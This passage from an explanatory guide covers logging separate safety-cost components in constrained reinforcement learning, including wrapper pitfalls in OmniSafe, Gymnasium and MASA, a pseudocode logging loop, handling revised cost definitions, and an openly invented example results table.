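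- The `ActionRepeat` wrapper applies one action for several steps. It adds up the combined cost but keeps only the last step's `info`. If a robot is outside on the first three of four repeated steps, its combined cost is 3 and its recorded boundary cost is 0. OmniSafe doesn't include this wrapper in its default set.

Where the last step's costs appear also depends on the software version. OmniSafe's main documentation shows a single environment created with its own automatic reset turned on, while another copy of the documentation shows it turned off. Gymnasium, a widely used interface for reinforcement learning environments, moved the reset to the following step in version 1.0 and removed `final_info`. Gymnasium also documents a choice between same-step and next-step resets, with `final_info` present only in same-step mode. The Farama Foundation's *Deep Dive* warns that some wrappers for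 parallel environments don't support same-step resets. Gymnasium's usual wrapper for episode statistics records only return, length and elapsed time, so it can't replace a cost log.

PowerZoo's *Wrappers* describes a safer arrangement, in which the OmniSafe wrapper passes on only the sum of a task's selected costs but keeps the named components in `info` in a fixed order. The components can then be logged, although OmniSafe's default log would still contain only the sum.

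### What MASA logs

MASA merges the costs earlier, when it calculates one cost from a state's labels. According to MASA's *Labels, Costs, and Infos*, `info` contains the labels, the cost, a violation flag and the running total at each step. At the end of an episode, MASA reports the total cost and whether it was within the budget.

A designer can recover binary component costs by counting labels. If the circling robot is labeled both "speeding" and "outside" on the same step, the combined cost may be 1, but she can add 1 to each component's total in the log. She can't recover graded costs this way, because a label records that the robot was speeding but not by how much.

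MASA sets the violation flag when a step's cost is at least 0.5. With the linear hazard cost from the earlier example, it would record no violations for the robot that followed the edge of the zone for six steps at a cost of 0.1 each. It would record one violation for the robot that cut through the middle, although that robot spent three steps inside the zone.

MASA's constraint class for multi-agent environments reports costs for each agent and each budget. Its developers say the library is at a very early stage, so these details may change.

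### A logging procedure

The most reliable place to sum component costs is just inside the automatic reset, before any wrapper can replace `info`. The summing code should be outside the time-limit wrapper, because otherwise it can't detect when the limit ends an episode. Any automatic reset built into the environment has to be off.

```
steps = 0
for each component i:
    run_total[i] = 0
    ep_total[i] = streak[i] = longest[i] = 0

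at every environment step:
    apply the action and read info
    steps = steps + 1
    for each component i:
        c = info[name of i]          # stop with an error if missing
        run_total[i] = run_total[i] + c
        ep_total[i]  = ep_total[i] + c
        if c > 0: streak[i] = streak[i] + 1
        else:     streak[i] = 0
        longest[i] = max(longest[i], streak[i])
    if the episode has ended:
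        save ep_total and longest
        set ep_total, streak and longest to 0
        only now reset the environment

at every policy update, for each component i:
    log mean of the saved ep_total[i]
    log that mean / limit[i]
    log share of saved episodes with ep_total[i] > limit[i]
    log run_total[i] / steps
    log mean of the saved longest[i]
    log multiplier[i]
```

The code should stop when a component's name is missing, because defaulting to zero would make a lost component look like perfect safety. If the environment omits components that have no cost on the current step, the designer needs to list the names that may be absent. Each parallel environment needs its own episode totals.

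Researchers can check the logged component costs against the combined cost. If the combined cost is a sum, its total in each episode should equal the sum of the component totals. If the costs are binary and the combined cost is 1 whenever any constraint is violated, its total should lie between the largest component total and the sum of the component totals. If the combined total exceeds that sum, the log is missing some steps or the environment has an unlisted cost.

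### Changes to a cost definition

Designers often revise their cost definitions during a project. Suppose the circling robot's designer lowers the speed threshold from 2.0 to 1.8 m/s halfway through training, and the robot's speeding cost doubles from 15 to 30 steps per episode. The robot's behavior hasn't changed, but the curve looks like a sudden failure. The multiplier will also start to rise, because the cost is now above its limit of 20.

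Giving the new cost its own name, such as `speed_v2`, keeps two different measurements from appearing as one curve in the log. The new cost also needs its own cost rate, calculated from the step at which it was introduced. If the designer has saved the robot's speed at every step, she can calculate the new cost for earlier episodes too. Saving the speeds takes more storage, but it lets her compare episodes from before and after the change. She still can't tell from the recalculated costs how the robot would have learned under the new rule.

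Reporting each cost separately keeps some results comparable when the constraints change. Adding a rule about vases can raise the sum and the any-violation indicator for the same behaviour, so combined costs from before and after can't be compared, but the speeding and boundary costs still can. Labelling each cost by name also prevents mix-ups between files. If a program stores costs as a plain list and a developer inserts the vase cost between the other two, the same column will hold costs for different rules in old and new files.

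### A model results table

A results table can show results for the final policy alongside those from training. The invented figures below describe five training runs of 5 million steps with 1,000-step episodes, each followed by 100 evaluation episodes in which the policy chose its actions as it did in training. The average return was 61, with a range of 55 to 66 across runs.

| | Speeding | Boundary | Either rule | Vase contact |
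|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 20 | 5 | None | None |
| **Evaluation** | | | | |
| Mean cost (range over runs) | 18.6 (17.1–19.8) | 4.7 (3.9–5.8) | 21.9 (21.4–22.4) | 0.02 (0–0.05) |
| Ratio to limit | 0.93 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Episodes above limit | 31% | 22% | – | – |
| Runs within limit | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | – | – |
| **Training** | | | | |
| Cost rate | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.00006 |
| Mean longest run of steps | 7.2 | 3.1 | 7.9 | 0.05 |
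| Final multiplier | 1.1 | 3.2 | – | – |

The largest normalised cost of the average policy is 0.94, which on its own would count as a success. But the table also shows that one run in five exceeded the boundary limit, and that the robots averaged 31 steps of speeding and 9 steps out of bounds per training episode, well above both limits. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but it would not be if people were standing outside the boundary during training.
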